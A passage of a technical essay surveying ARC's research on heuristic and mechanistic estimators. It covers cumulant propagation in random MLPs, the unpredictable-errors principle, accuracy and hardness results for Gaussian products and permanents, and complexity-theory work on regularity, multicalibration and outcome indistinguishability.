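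*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies cumulant propagation to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks of weight matrices and activation functions. The inputs are random, but the weights are those of one particular network. The method starts from the known cumulants of the inputs and updates them at each step until it reaches the output.

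The weight matrix is the easy part because each new value is a weighted sum of old ones, Yₐ = Σᵢ WₐᵢXᵢ, and cumulants are linear in each of their entries. The covariance of Yₐ and Y_b is therefore the sum of WₐᵢW_bⱼCov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) over all i and j. Each term of a third-order cumulant has three weights, and higher orders follow the same pattern. This step is exact, so any error in the result comes from the input cumulants.

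The activation function is harder because it changes the shape of the distribution. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Wu and colleagues rewrite the function as a Hermite expansion, a sum of multiples of the polynomials 1, t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t and so on, where t is the input after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. These polynomials are uncorrelated when t is a standard Gaussian, so stopping the sum at a given degree gives the approximation of that degree with the smallest average squared error. For a standard Gaussian input, the expansion of ReLU begins 0.40 + 0.50t + 0.20(t² − 1), and the constant term is the mean output.

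The coefficients show how ReLU changes a covariance. Suppose two neurons are jointly Gaussian before the activation, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have covariance c. Each order k of the expansion contributes a term proportional to cᵏ, so their covariance after ReLU is

0.25c + 0.080c² + 0.0066c⁴ + …

In a random network with n neurons per layer, the covariance of two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, or about 0.06 when n is 256. At that size, the first term alone gives about 98% of the true value. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which is 1 here, so the first term gives 0.25 when the true value is 0.34. Making the network wider does not reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately. When K is 2, for example, they calculate the variance of each Gaussian neuron exactly and keep only the first term for pairs of different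 neurons.

If the method also tracks higher cumulants, the series becomes a sum over diagrams, each showing one way to link the neurons through their cumulants. The sum includes only diagrams that connect all the neurons in question. The method truncates this sum too, so it discards both the later terms of the expansion and every cumulant above order K that it does not specifically track. What it discards at one layer is missing from the calculation at the next. In wide, shallow random networks, these losses are small enough for the method to beat sampling.

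Parts of this method are much older than ARC. Wu and colleagues note that Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published formulas in 1999 for the mean and variance of ReLU and several other activation functions on Gaussian inputs.

### Deduction and projection

Wu's thesis describes deduction-projection, a general pattern behind such methods. A deduction step calculates exactly how a distribution changes, for example when it passes through a layer. The result is usually too complicated to keep calculating with, so a projection step replaces it with a similar distribution from a simpler family. Without the projections, the calculation would be exact but would usually take too long.

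In covariance propagation, the simpler family is the Gaussians. The projection picks the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the true distribution, which is also the closest Gaussian by a standard measure, KL divergence. This can lose information. For example, suppose a neuron's value is −1 or +1 with equal probability. It has mean 0 and variance 1, so the projection replaces it with a standard Gaussian. The estimated mean after ReLU is then 0.40, while the true mean is 0.5. A mixture of two Gaussians could keep the two separate peaks but would take more calculation. Wu suggests mixtures as one way to extend the method, and notes that cumulant propagation above the second order has no similarly neat description in terms of projection.

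These estimators don't take a separate argument π. Wu suggests we can say that the designer has already built the relevant insight into the estimator, or that the choice of simpler family is itself the argument. The goal is more modest than a universal G that could estimate any mathematical quantity. ARC's current plan still has a place for π. ARC would turn facts about what a model has learned into advice for a mechanistic estimator, use the estimator to calculate a quantity such as the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce that estimate.

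### How estimates fail

An estimator can produce impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, X and Y have covariance 0.9, and so do Y and Z. If cumulant propagation does not track the pair X and Z, it sets their covariance to 0. Its estimate for the mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square is never negative. A natural repair here is to assume that X and Z are related only through Y. Their covariance is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate becomes 0.42.

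Christiano and colleagues know of no similar fix for higher-order cumulants that avoids an exponential increase in running time. Replacing each negative estimate with 0 would discard information, and a simple version of that rule breaks linearity. Cumulant propagation therefore has all the properties in the table except respect for proofs. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six, and Wu reported in a 2025 thesis that there was still no satisfactory list of properties and no construction of an estimator.

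Estimates also fail when nobody has noticed that two conditions are related. Christiano and colleagues estimated the total weight of all the round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once, where a trip's weight is the product of the weights of its connections. One of their methods picks connections at random, favoring heavier ones, and treats the condition that every point has exactly one outgoing connection as independent of the condition that every point has exactly one incoming connection. This worked well on many random networks, but when a few connections were very heavy it did worse than the crudest estimate. Picking the same heavy connection twice violates both conditions at once, so they are far from independent. Correcting for repeated picks improved the estimate considerably.

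A true argument can also make an estimate worse by chance. In the square-root example, the digit of √101 moves the estimate from 90 to 90.5, away from the true sum of 78. Christiano and colleagues therefore do not require every argument to improve the estimate. Someone who cherry-picks arguments, for instance by revealing only the positive terms of a sum, can move the estimate much further from the true value.

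Hearing arguments from both sides does not solve the problem. Suppose a sum has 10,000 terms, each with a 1/3 chance of being +2 and a 2/3 chance of being −1. The expected total is 0, and the true total will usually be within about 300 of it. Two debaters take turns revealing one term each, one arguing for a high total and the other for a low one. Each pair of turns reveals a +2 and a −1, which raises the estimate by 1, so after 1,000 turns each the estimate is 1,000. Christiano and colleagues give an infinite version in which the estimate grows without limit, although the true sum is almost surely finite. They also construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but for which well-chosen arguments can keep the estimate swinging between those two values forever.

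A careful listener would ask how the speaker chose the arguments. If someone trying to push the estimate up found only weak arguments, that is a reason to lower it. But G receives only the arguments, with no information about who selected them or why. Christiano and colleagues think the worst cases involve only badly behaved quantities, though they have no precise definition of that class.

### The reference-class objection

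A sceptic may object that heuristic arguments are ordinary statistics about an unstated reference class rather than a new kind of reasoning, and that the estimate depends on which class is chosen. Any particular number is either prime or not, so a probability of 1/ln N seems to describe a population, such as all the numbers up to N. Likewise, a gate-by-gate estimate might only describe what is typical of circuits with a certain layout. The circuit that uses x₁ twice lends the objection some support, since the same function gets an estimate of 7/16 or 3/8 depending on how it is written.

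ARC treats G(Y | π) as the best guess of an observer who has done the calculations in π and no others. Suppose someone picks a number p at random between 0 and 1, makes a coin that lands heads with probability p, and flips it. An observer who knows only this procedure should put the chance of heads at 1/2. One who also knows p should say p, and one who saw the flip should say 0 or 1. Their answers differ because they know different things. In the same way, 7/16 is a reasonable estimate for someone who hasn't noticed that both AND gates read x₁, and 3/8 is right for someone who has.

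This explains what an estimate can mean without a population but does not show that the observer's default guesses will be accurate. Christiano and colleagues face the same difficulty with models that have an explicit reference class. In Harald Cramér's model of the primes, for example, each number x above 1 belongs to a random set with probability 1/ln x. A statement is likely to be true of the primes if it holds for nearly all such sets. The model leaves out the 30% correction for twin primes, and mathematicians rely on informal judgement to decide which questions it suits.

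Christiano and colleagues point out that if people could refine an estimate by proving facts about the primes and then considering only random sets that share those facts, they could reach any conclusion by choosing which facts to prove. A formal estimator needs a rule that accepts the parity correction but rejects this kind of selective argument, and nobody has found one that works in general.

The objection is therefore stronger against claims that an estimate is accurate than against the calculation of the estimate. Wu and colleagues' estimator analyses the weights of one network without reference to other networks. But their proof that its error is small averages over networks with random weights, so it doesn't guarantee a small error for any particular trained network.

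## Should the errors of a good estimate be unpredictable?

In probability theory, the best estimate of an unknown quantity has an error that nobody can predict from the information used to make the estimate. Suppose someone rolls two dice and shows only the first. Let X be the number on the first die and Y the total. The conditional expectation E[Y | X], the average of Y for a given X, is X + 3.5. If the first die shows a 6, the estimate is 9.5. The total could be anything from 7 to 12, so the error is between −2.5 and 2.5, and the six possible errors average to zero. The same is true for every value of X, so E[Y − E[Y | X] | X] = 0.

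Other guesses can be right on average and still have predictable errors. Guessing 7 every time ignores the first die, so anyone who sees a 6 knows that the guess cannot be too high. Doubling the first die also averages 7, but its high guesses tend to be too high and its low guesses too low. It gives 12 after a 6, when the total averages 9.5, and 2 after a 1, when the total averages 4.5.

Christiano and colleagues propose a similar standard for heuristic estimators. Their principle of unpredictable errors is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors from the arguments it already has. They compare it to a rule for ideal Bayesian reasoners, who can never predict the direction of their next change of mind, because if they expected to raise an estimate later, they would raise it now.

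ARC wanted such a principle because linearity and respect for proofs do not rule out enough algorithms. Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis describes an algorithm for Boolean circuits that has both properties. It lists the constraints that these properties place on the estimates, then solves for numbers that satisfy them. But its estimates change when someone adds an argument that contains no useful information. A third property might exclude such algorithms. ARC also hoped to replace the vague question of what a reasonable estimator would do with the mathematical question of whether any polynomial-time algorithm has all the required properties.

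The dice example does not apply directly to the sum of twenty particular digits. The total of two dice varies from roll to roll, so the errors of an estimate have an average, but the sum of the digits is a fixed number, and so is the error of any estimate of it. Christiano and colleagues tried two ways of defining "unpredictable" for fixed numbers.

### Estimating one's own error

Their first definition replaces both expectations in the dice formula with the estimator itself. In its simplest form, it requires that

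G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0,

where Π is the set of arguments. If the estimator has to estimate the error of its own estimate, using the same arguments, the answer must be zero. The full property, called iterated estimation, also covers arguments that the estimator has not yet received. If Π′ is a subset of Π, then G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) must equal G(Y | Π′).

In the square-root example, the estimate of the sum is 90.5 once the estimator has the sixth digit of √101. Suppose it must now estimate what its answer will be when it also has the sixth digit of √102. Iterated estimation requires it to answer 90.5. The later estimate will be 90, but finding that out requires an argument the estimator does not have yet.

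A more elaborate condition, error orthogonality, also considers the estimator's estimates of other quantities. For any X and Y, and any subsets Π₁ and Π₂ of Π, it requires that

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The error in the estimate of Y should seem unrelated to the estimate of X, as long as the estimate of X uses only arguments that the estimate of Y already takes into account. If the two were related, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

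The restriction to arguments already in Π is essential. Before anyone calculates a digit, the estimate of the sum is 90. If the digit of √101 is high, the true sum is probably above 90, so the error is correlated with that digit. The expected product of the error and the digit is 8.25, the variance of a random digit. This correlation is not a flaw in the estimate, because the estimate did not use the digit. Once the estimate includes the digit, the correlation disappears.

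Both properties concern the estimator's own estimates of its errors, which can be wrong. The gate-by-gate estimate for the circuit that uses x₁ twice is too high by 1/16. An estimator with no argument about x₁ can estimate this error as zero, as the definition requires, but anyone who notices the repeated input can predict the error exactly. An estimator could therefore satisfy iterated estimation and still make systematic errors.

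The property also doesn't protect against cherry-picking. If someone plans to reveal only the positive terms of a sum, the estimator's prediction of its later answer must still equal its present answer, even though the person choosing the terms knows the later answer will be much higher.

One of the two drawbacks Christiano and colleagues identify is that an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation through a special rule. Whenever it had to estimate a quantity of the form G(Y | Π) from arguments Π′ that are part of Π, it could return G(Y | Π′). It would then pass the test without being any better at estimating anything else. They don't know whether an estimator with such a rule could also satisfy linearity and respect for proofs. If it could, the new properties would exclude almost no estimators.

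The properties also give little help in designing an estimator. Linearity immediately limits what an estimator can return for simple sums, but even the simplest consequence of iterated estimation involves an expression that contains the estimator's own code, which nobody has written yet.

### Averaging over many quantities

The second definition avoids self-reference by judging the estimator from outside. It takes a probability distribution over quantities, such as the permanents of random matrices, and averages the errors over that distribution. Let f be an estimate of Y, and let X be a predictor, meaning some number that one can calculate from the description of Y. The estimate is X-accurate if

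E[(Y − f)X] = 0.

When X is the constant 1, this means the errors average to zero. When X is f itself, the estimate is called self-accurate. If the errors of a self-accurate estimate also average to zero, they are uncorrelated with the estimate's value. An estimate that is accurate for every predictor in some set is multiaccurate. The term comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where it describes predictions that show no bias on a given set of statistical tests.

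The dice show the difference between these conditions. The table gives the average of the error multiplied by each predictor.

| Guess for the total | Error × 1 | Error × first die | Error × guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First die plus 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 7 | 0 | 2.92 | 0 |
| Twice the first die | 0 | −2.92 | −5.83 |

Christiano and colleagues prove that an estimate is X-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of X cannot reduce its average squared error. Linear regression chooses the weights on its predictors to minimise this error, so the resulting estimate is accurate for every predictor and for itself.

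Accuracy also requires some competence, whereas an estimator with little knowledge of a subject could satisfy iterated estimation by being consistently ignorant. To be accurate for a large set of predictors, an estimator must use the information in each one and combine it sensibly. Regression seems to offer an easy way to do this, with the estimate from each argument as a predictor. Christiano and colleagues tested this idea on two problems.

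### Products of Gaussian variables

The first problem is to find the average product of n jointly Gaussian variables with mean 0, given their covariances. It is one of the simplest problems whose answer is too hard to compute or even approximate, and it isolates the difficulty of multiplication gates.

A theorem that Leon Isserlis published in 1918 gives the exact answer. It takes every way of dividing the variables into pairs, multiplies the covariances of the pairs, and adds up the results. For four variables, with Σᵢⱼ as the covariance of variables i and j, the answer is

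Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃.

Ten variables have 945 pairings and twenty have about 650 million.

The allowed arguments are partial sums, which include only some of the pairings. A partial sum can be easy to calculate even when it has an enormous number of terms. For example, one can split 100 variables into 25 groups of four and allow pairs only within a group. Each group has three pairings, so multiplying the 25 three-term sums together covers 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, pairings of the whole set.

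To define accuracy, Christiano and colleagues draw every covariance between two different variables independently from a standard Gaussian, so the products for any two pairings are uncorrelated. A single partial sum is always self-accurate, and its errors average to zero. The estimator must merge two partial sums into an estimate that is accurate for both of them and for itself.

Adding the two sums counts the shared pairings twice. Suppose each sum covers 100 pairings and they share 50. The average product of either partial sum with the true answer is 100, the number of pairings it covers. The average product of the two partial sums is 50, the number they share. If both sums get the same weight w, accuracy requires 100 = w(100 + 50), so w is 2/3. With no overlap the weight would be 1, and with complete overlap it would be 1/2. Calculating the weight therefore requires knowing the size of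 the overlap.

Christiano and colleagues prove that finding the overlap is #P-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P. This class contains the counting versions of problems in NP, such as finding how many inputs make a circuit output 1. A fast algorithm for the overlap would therefore also imply that P equals NP.

Their proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three bits to have a stated value. They encode choices of the bits as pairings. In the first set of pairings, every bit keeps the same value throughout the formula, but some clauses may be false. In the second, every clause is true, but a bit may have different values in different clauses. Both sets can be described compactly, so both partial sums are easy to calculate. A pairing in both sets is a consistent choice of bits that makes every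 clause true, so counting the overlap counts the formula's solutions.

This systematic error is unusual because it has a pattern but may not be efficiently predictable. An estimator with the wrong weights would make errors correlated with numbers it has already calculated, yet working out the correction could take too long to be practical.

The theorem applies only to exact, weighted sums of the two arguments. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other efficient method of merging them is accurate either. An argument could include advice on how to merge it with others, but the researchers suspect the estimator would need separate advice for every pair.

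Approximate accuracy is easier to achieve. One can draw random pairings from one set, see what fraction belongs to the other, and use the estimated overlap in the regression. This takes polynomial time unless some of the arguments are nearly redundant. If two sets of a billion pairings share all but one, the guaranteed bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of about 10³⁶. One could drop either of two such arguments and lose almost nothing, but redundancy spread across many arguments is harder to handle. Christiano and colleagues believe that a modified regression would avoid the long running time but would probably not be self-accurate. They leave open whether an efficient method could achieve both accuracy and self-accuracy.

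### The permanent of a matrix

In the second problem, the arguments are easy to merge accurately, but the result can be absurd. The permanent of an n × n matrix is a sum of products, each of which takes one entry from every row and every column. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. The determinant has the same terms, but half of them have a minus sign, which makes it easy to calculate. Computing the permanent is #P-hard even when every entry is 0 or 1.

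A 3 × 3 matrix has six such products, and the presumption of independence gives three estimates of their sum:

- The row estimate multiplies the averages of the three rows and then multiplies by 6. It ignores the rule that the entries must come from different columns.
- The column estimate does the same with the columns and ignores the rule about rows.
- The matrix estimate cubes the average of all nine entries and multiplies by 6, so it ignores both rules.

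Christiano and colleagues merge these estimates by regression over matrices whose entries are independent standard Gaussians. For 3 × 3 matrices, the merged estimate is about 0.87 times the sum of the row and column estimates, minus 0.30 times the matrix estimate. Subtracting the matrix estimate corrects for information that the row and column estimates share.

A matrix with a single entry of 10 and eight zeros has a permanent of 0, because every product contains a zero. The row and column estimates are also 0, but the matrix estimate is about 8.2, so the merged estimate is about −2.5. A one-line proof shows that a matrix without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent, so respect for proofs requires an estimate of at least 0.

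An estimator could return the same positive constant for every matrix without negative entries and use regression for the rest, but Christiano and colleagues reject this rule as artificial. With the right constants, it might satisfy all the accuracy conditions, yet it would ignore all three arguments in exactly the cases where the proof applies.

They find a more natural estimate by multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the matrix estimate. This equals the matrix estimate times two correction factors, one because the entries must come from different rows and one because they must come from different columns. It is never negative when the matrix has no negative entries, and it gives the correct answer of 0 in the example above.

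But this estimate is not accurate. The sixteen 2 × 2 matrices of 0s and 1s have an average permanent of 0.5, while the estimates average only 0.41, if the matrix of all zeros, for which the formula is undefined, counts as 0. Multiplying every estimate by 1.22 would correct the average but make the estimate for the matrix of all ones wrong, raising it from the true value of 2 to 2.44.

The accuracy test has therefore found a real bias in a sensible estimate. Christiano and colleagues take the conflict as evidence against accuracy, because accuracy works by adding corrections and does not suit an estimate built by multiplying them. This evidence is weaker than the #P-hardness result, because they only failed to find a natural estimate that meets both requirements and did not prove that none exists.

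### A principle without a formal statement

Their most basic objection to accuracy is that someone has to choose the distribution. An estimate can be accurate over random Gaussian matrices and biased over matrices of 0s and 1s, and the definition doesn't determine which distribution matters for a particular matrix. ARC wanted an estimate to depend only on the arguments so as to avoid this reference-class problem, and accuracy brings it back. The problem would be worse for a trained network, because nobody knows of a natural distribution from which its weights are a random draw.

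For these reasons, Christiano and colleagues rejected accuracy as a substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality. They still believed that a good estimator, if one exists, should satisfy some formal version of the principle, but they had none to recommend. Their results make it look unpromising to collect all the known predictors and remove every correlation between them and the error. The results do not imply that every efficient estimator has a hidden bias, or that no definition can work.

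In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and others proposed logical induction, another way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts. A logical inductor gives a probability to every logical statement, such as the claim that the trillionth digit of π is 7, and updates as proofs arrive. It does this by giving more weight to prediction algorithms that have done well so far. Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimator whose support comes from reasoning about the structure of a quantity rather than from a good track record.

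By the time the paper appeared in October 2024, ARC had mostly moved on to activation modelling, which aims to describe the numbers inside a network statistically and use that description to answer questions about the network. ARC's more recent posts are largely about matching the accuracy of sampling, and it does not appear to have published a new formal statement of the principle.

However, ARC has returned to the permanent with a different standard of success. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) compares an estimator's mean squared error over random instances with that of sampling. The paper's method, a form of deduction-projection, multiplies in one factor at a time and keeps the parts of the result likely to matter most once the remaining factors are included. It roughly matches or beats sampling on several problems, including counting the solutions of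 random formulas with three conditions per clause. The worst cases of that same counting problem made the overlap of two partial sums so hard to find.

The results for permanents depend on the matrix's entries. If each entry is −1 or 1 at random, ARC found it trivial to match sampling, because any two products in the permanent are uncorrelated. If the entries are 0 or 1, its method is still well behind sampling. Wu and colleagues also list permanents among the problems that could test whether mechanistic estimates can match any other estimation method.

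Mean squared error is easier to work with than unpredictability, and a small mean squared error limits the size of any systematic error. But the remaining error can still follow a pattern. For example, an estimate that is always 0.01 too high has a mean squared error of 0.0001, but its error is completely predictable.

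## Can an estimate's errors be made to look random to every limited observer?

The size of an estimate's errors doesn't determine whether a limited observer can find a pattern in them. Suppose a function outputs 0 on half of its inputs and 1 on the other half, and no efficient test can tell the two halves apart better than chance. An estimate of 1/2 for every input is off by 1/2 every time, but no efficient test can predict better than chance whether it will be too high or too low.

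Complexity theorists have proved that, for every function, they can choose a collection of tests in advance and correct an estimate until none of those tests detects much of a pattern in its errors. The corrected estimate can be far simpler than the function.

### The regularity lemma

Let g be a function that assigns each input x a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that a language model refuses prompt x. Let F be a collection of tests, each of which also assigns every input a number from 0 to 1. A yes-or-no test assigns 1 to the inputs it selects and 0 to the rest. In *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2009), Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved a result that holds for any such g and F, any probability distribution over the inputs and any tolerance ε above 0. There is always an estimate h, built from about 1/ε² members of F, such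 that

|E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))]| ≤ ε for every test f in F.

For a yes-or-no test, the quantity between the bars is the average error, with errors on unselected inputs counted as 0. On the selected inputs, h tends to be too low if this quantity is well above zero and too high if it is well below zero.

The name comes from graph theory. By Szemerédi's regularity lemma, any large, dense network can be split into a small number of parts so that the connections between most pairs of parts are spread almost randomly. Here, h is the simple description, and g − h is the part that looks random.

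The condition is multiaccuracy with a tolerance, and the tests serve as the predictors. The #P-hardness result of Christiano and colleagues concerns exact accuracy. The lemma does not contradict it, because the lemma allows an error of ε and shows only that a suitable h exists. Someone still has to choose a distribution, but only over the inputs of one function rather than over a range of similar problems. For a language model, it could be the distribution of prompts that users send.

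The lemma also requires someone to choose the observers in advance. Boaz Barak explored a similar idea in 2015 and 2016, seeking estimates that seem reasonable to a large, fixed class of observers. Christiano and colleagues instead wanted an estimate to satisfy only the observers represented by the arguments it receives. They hoped this narrower aim would allow a much broader range of possible observers.

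### Correcting an estimate step by step

The proof of the lemma is a procedure for finding h. It starts with h(x) = 1/2 for every input. No error can then be larger than 1/2, so the mean squared error is at most 1/4. The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Look for a test f in F for which E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))] is above ε or below −ε. If there is none, stop.
2. If the value is above ε, add εf(x) to h(x) for every x. If it is below −ε, subtract εf(x) instead.
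3. Clip h by replacing any value above 1 with 1 and any value below 0 with 0.

To see why this must end, suppose a test gives a value above ε. After step 2, the mean squared error is

E[(g − h − εf)²] = E[(g − h)²] − 2εE[f(g − h)] + ε²E[f²].

The middle term lowers the error by more than 2ε², because E[f(g − h)] is above ε. The last term raises it by at most ε², because f is never above 1. The mean squared error therefore falls by more than ε². The same calculation works for subtraction. Clipping cannot undo this reduction. Since g is always between 0 and 1, moving h back into that range brings it closer to g.

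The mean squared error starts at no more than 0.25, each update lowers it by more than ε², and it cannot fall below zero, so there are fewer than 1/(4ε²) updates. With ε = 0.1, that is fewer than 25. Estimating g on a new input means running the chosen tests, adding or subtracting 0.1 times each result, and clipping along the way.

Trevisan and colleagues let values range from −1 to 1 and start at 0, which gives a limit of 1/ε² updates. The version that starts at 1/2 follows *Supersimulators* (2025) by Dwork and Tankala, who also round h after each update so that a circuit can store it. Rounding reduces the gain, which raises the limit to 1/(3ε²), or 33 updates when ε = 0.1.

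The table shows one update for the whole numbers from 1 to 8, all equally likely, where g is 1 for primes and 0 otherwise. The test selects odd numbers.

| Input x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Old h(x) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Old error | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
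| Test f(x) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New h(x) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| New error | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

The errors on odd numbers add up to 1, so the test's value is 1/8, or 0.125. This is above 0.1, so h rises by 0.1 on odd numbers. The test's value falls to 0.075, and the mean squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.23. The estimate gets worse for 1, which is odd but not prime.

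Suppose the only other test in F selects even numbers. Its value is −0.125, so a second update lowers h to 0.4 on even numbers, and the process stops. But the remaining errors have an obvious pattern. Three of the four odd numbers are prime, so an estimate of 0.6 is too low by 0.15 on average. This is within the tolerance because odd numbers are half of the inputs, and half of 0.15 is 0.075. A test that selected primes would have a value of 0.225, but F does not contain one.

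### Tests larger than the estimate

If F contains every circuit with at most s gates, h needs about s/ε² gates, however complex g is, so h is larger than the tests it passes. Trevisan and colleagues show that for any given size, there is a function for which every h of that size fails some test. Their example is slightly too complex for h to approximate but simple enough to be one of the tests. Using the function to test its own estimate easily reveals the errors.

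The number of tests in h is also hard to reduce. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, describe an earlier proof that any h must call the tests at least about 1/ε² times if it uses them as black boxes.

Dwork and Tankala avoid the size limit by letting the size of h depend on g. After each update, they enlarge F to include tests far bigger than the current h. The mean squared error still falls by about ε² each time, so the process must end, with an h that passes tests much larger than itself. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a function with no good estimate of one size may have a good estimate of another size.

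For ε = 0.1, every function on n-bit inputs has an estimate h, with some number of gates s, that passes every test with up to s¹⁰⁰ gates. However, the only upper limit on s that Dwork and Tankala give for this case is n raised to a power of about 10³⁰⁰, and nobody could build an estimate of that size.

### Multicalibration

An estimate can be right on average for a group and still have errors that depend on its own value. Suppose a program predicts the five-year survival chances of patients at two hospitals. At each hospital, half of the patients get a prediction of 0.7 and half get 0.3. The table shows the fraction who survive.

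| Patients | Prediction of 0.7 | Prediction of 0.3 | All predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Hospital B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both hospitals | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The average prediction at each hospital is 0.5, which is correct, so the program is multiaccurate for tests that select one hospital. It is also calibrated overall, because 70% of all patients with a prediction of 0.7 survive, as do 30% of those with a prediction of 0.3. But anyone who knows both the hospital and the prediction can predict the error. A prediction of 0.7 is 0.2 too low at hospital A and 0.2 too high at hospital B.

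Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration within every group. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, define it as the condition that for every test f in F and every value v that h takes,

|E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x)) | h(x) = v]| ≤ ε.

The average now covers only inputs with the same estimate, so errors on inputs estimated at 0.7 cannot cancel errors on inputs estimated at 0.3. In practice the definition exempts values of v that occur very rarely. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and others introduced multicalibration in 2018 as a standard of fairness, to prevent predictions about loans or medical risk from being reliable overall but misleading for a particular group.

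### Outcome indistinguishability

A single patient either survives or doesn't, so there may be no way to check a predicted survival probability of 0.7. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, instead ask whether anyone could tell real outcomes from outcomes that a program generates from its own predictions. The outcome for an input x is 1 with the true probability g(x) in the real case, and with the predicted probability h(x) in the generated case. A distinguisher receives an input and an outcome, and answers yes or no. The predictions satisfy outcome indistinguishability if, for every distinguisher in the chosen class, the probability of a yes differs by at most ε between the two cases.

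In the prime example, a distinguisher might output yes when the number is odd and the outcome is 1. It outputs yes with probability 0.375 on real outcomes and 0.3 on outcomes generated from the corrected estimate. The difference, 0.075, equals the value of the test that selects odd numbers.

Dwork and colleagues describe four levels, with the example of a medical board auditing a program that predicts patients' survival. In the table, s is the size of the board's test, q is the number of predictions it may request, and d is the number of bits in a patient's record. The last column gives upper limits on the size of a program that passes, leaving out constant factors, including some in the exponents.

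| Level | What the board sees | Size of program |
|---|---|---|
| No access | A patient's record and an outcome | s/ε² |
| Sample access | Also the prediction for that patient | s/ε² |
| Oracle access | Also predictions for any other patients it asks about | s × q^(1/ε²) |
| Code access | Also the program's code | d^(2^(1/ε²)) |

The lowest level is essentially multiaccuracy, and the next is essentially multicalibration. Program size increases sharply at the oracle-access level because each corrected program may contain q copies of the previous one. With q = 10 and ε = 0.1, the factor q^(1/ε²) is 10¹⁰⁰.

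Dwork and colleagues also show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable if certain counting problems are as hard as they seem. They divide the inputs into levels, and the function to be predicted gets harder with each level up. A test can check an answer at one level by querying the program on several inputs from the level below and combining the results. The test itself does little computing, but a program that passes at every level must solve the hardest problem. Being able to query the program, known as oracle access, therefore allows much stronger tests for the same amount of computing. They use this to argue that auditors need to be able to query a prediction program, not just read its past predictions.

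A program can pass the tests and still be wrong. If a rule fully determines who survives but is too complex for any test to detect, a program that gives everyone a 1/2 chance of survival can pass. Dwork and colleagues point out that people could learn an incorrect model whose faults no efficient inspection would reveal.

### The cost of stronger guarantees

*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a multiaccurate estimate may contain no information about yes-or-no outcomes, even when some test in F predicts 75% of them correctly. For example, suppose the estimate h is always 0 or 1 and disagrees with that test on a quarter of inputs, none of which are in the quarter where the test is wrong. The test has the same correlation with h as with the outcomes, so it detects no error in h. But h is wrong on both quarters, which makes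 it no better than guessing.

Such an estimate is badly calibrated, because it is stated with certainty but wrong half of the time. Casacuberta and colleagues show that adding overall calibration solves the problem. If h is multiaccurate and calibrated, guessing 1 whenever h is above 1/2 does about as well as the best test in F. Multiaccuracy implies that a test that predicts the outcomes well must agree equally well with h. No test can agree with h more than this rule does, because the rule always guesses the outcome that is more likely under h. Calibration ensures that the rule is right as often as h implies.

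In Dwork and Tankala's comparison, this combination, called calibrated multiaccuracy, needs about 1/ε² calls to tests, roughly the same as multiaccuracy alone. A strong form of multicalibration needs about 1/ε⁴ in known constructions. With ε = 0.1, that is 100 calls compared with 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Some definitions of approximate multicalibration are less demanding, which is why the limit for sample access in the table above is lower.

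The difference can be much larger in applications. The hardcore lemma, which Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995, states that if every small circuit gets a yes-or-no function wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs, then there is a large set of inputs on which small circuits do hardly better than guessing. The regularity lemma can be used to find such inputs by giving more weight to those on which h is further from g. Casacuberta and colleagues obtain a set of the best possible size, a fraction 2δ of all inputs, with about 1/(ε²δ²) calls to tests. An earlier construction from multicalibration needed about 1/(ε¹²δ⁶). If ε and δ are both 0.1, the number of calls falls from about 10¹⁸ to about 10,000.

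Multicalibration also needs more data than calibration alone when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that it then takes about 1/ε³ samples. Calibration takes only about 1/ε², because one can simply predict the overall average for everyone. With ε = 0.01, multicalibration takes about a million samples and calibration about 10,000. The original multicalibration algorithm needed about 1/ε⁷, or 10¹⁴. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives examples of statistics more complex than the mean that need about 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁵ samples.

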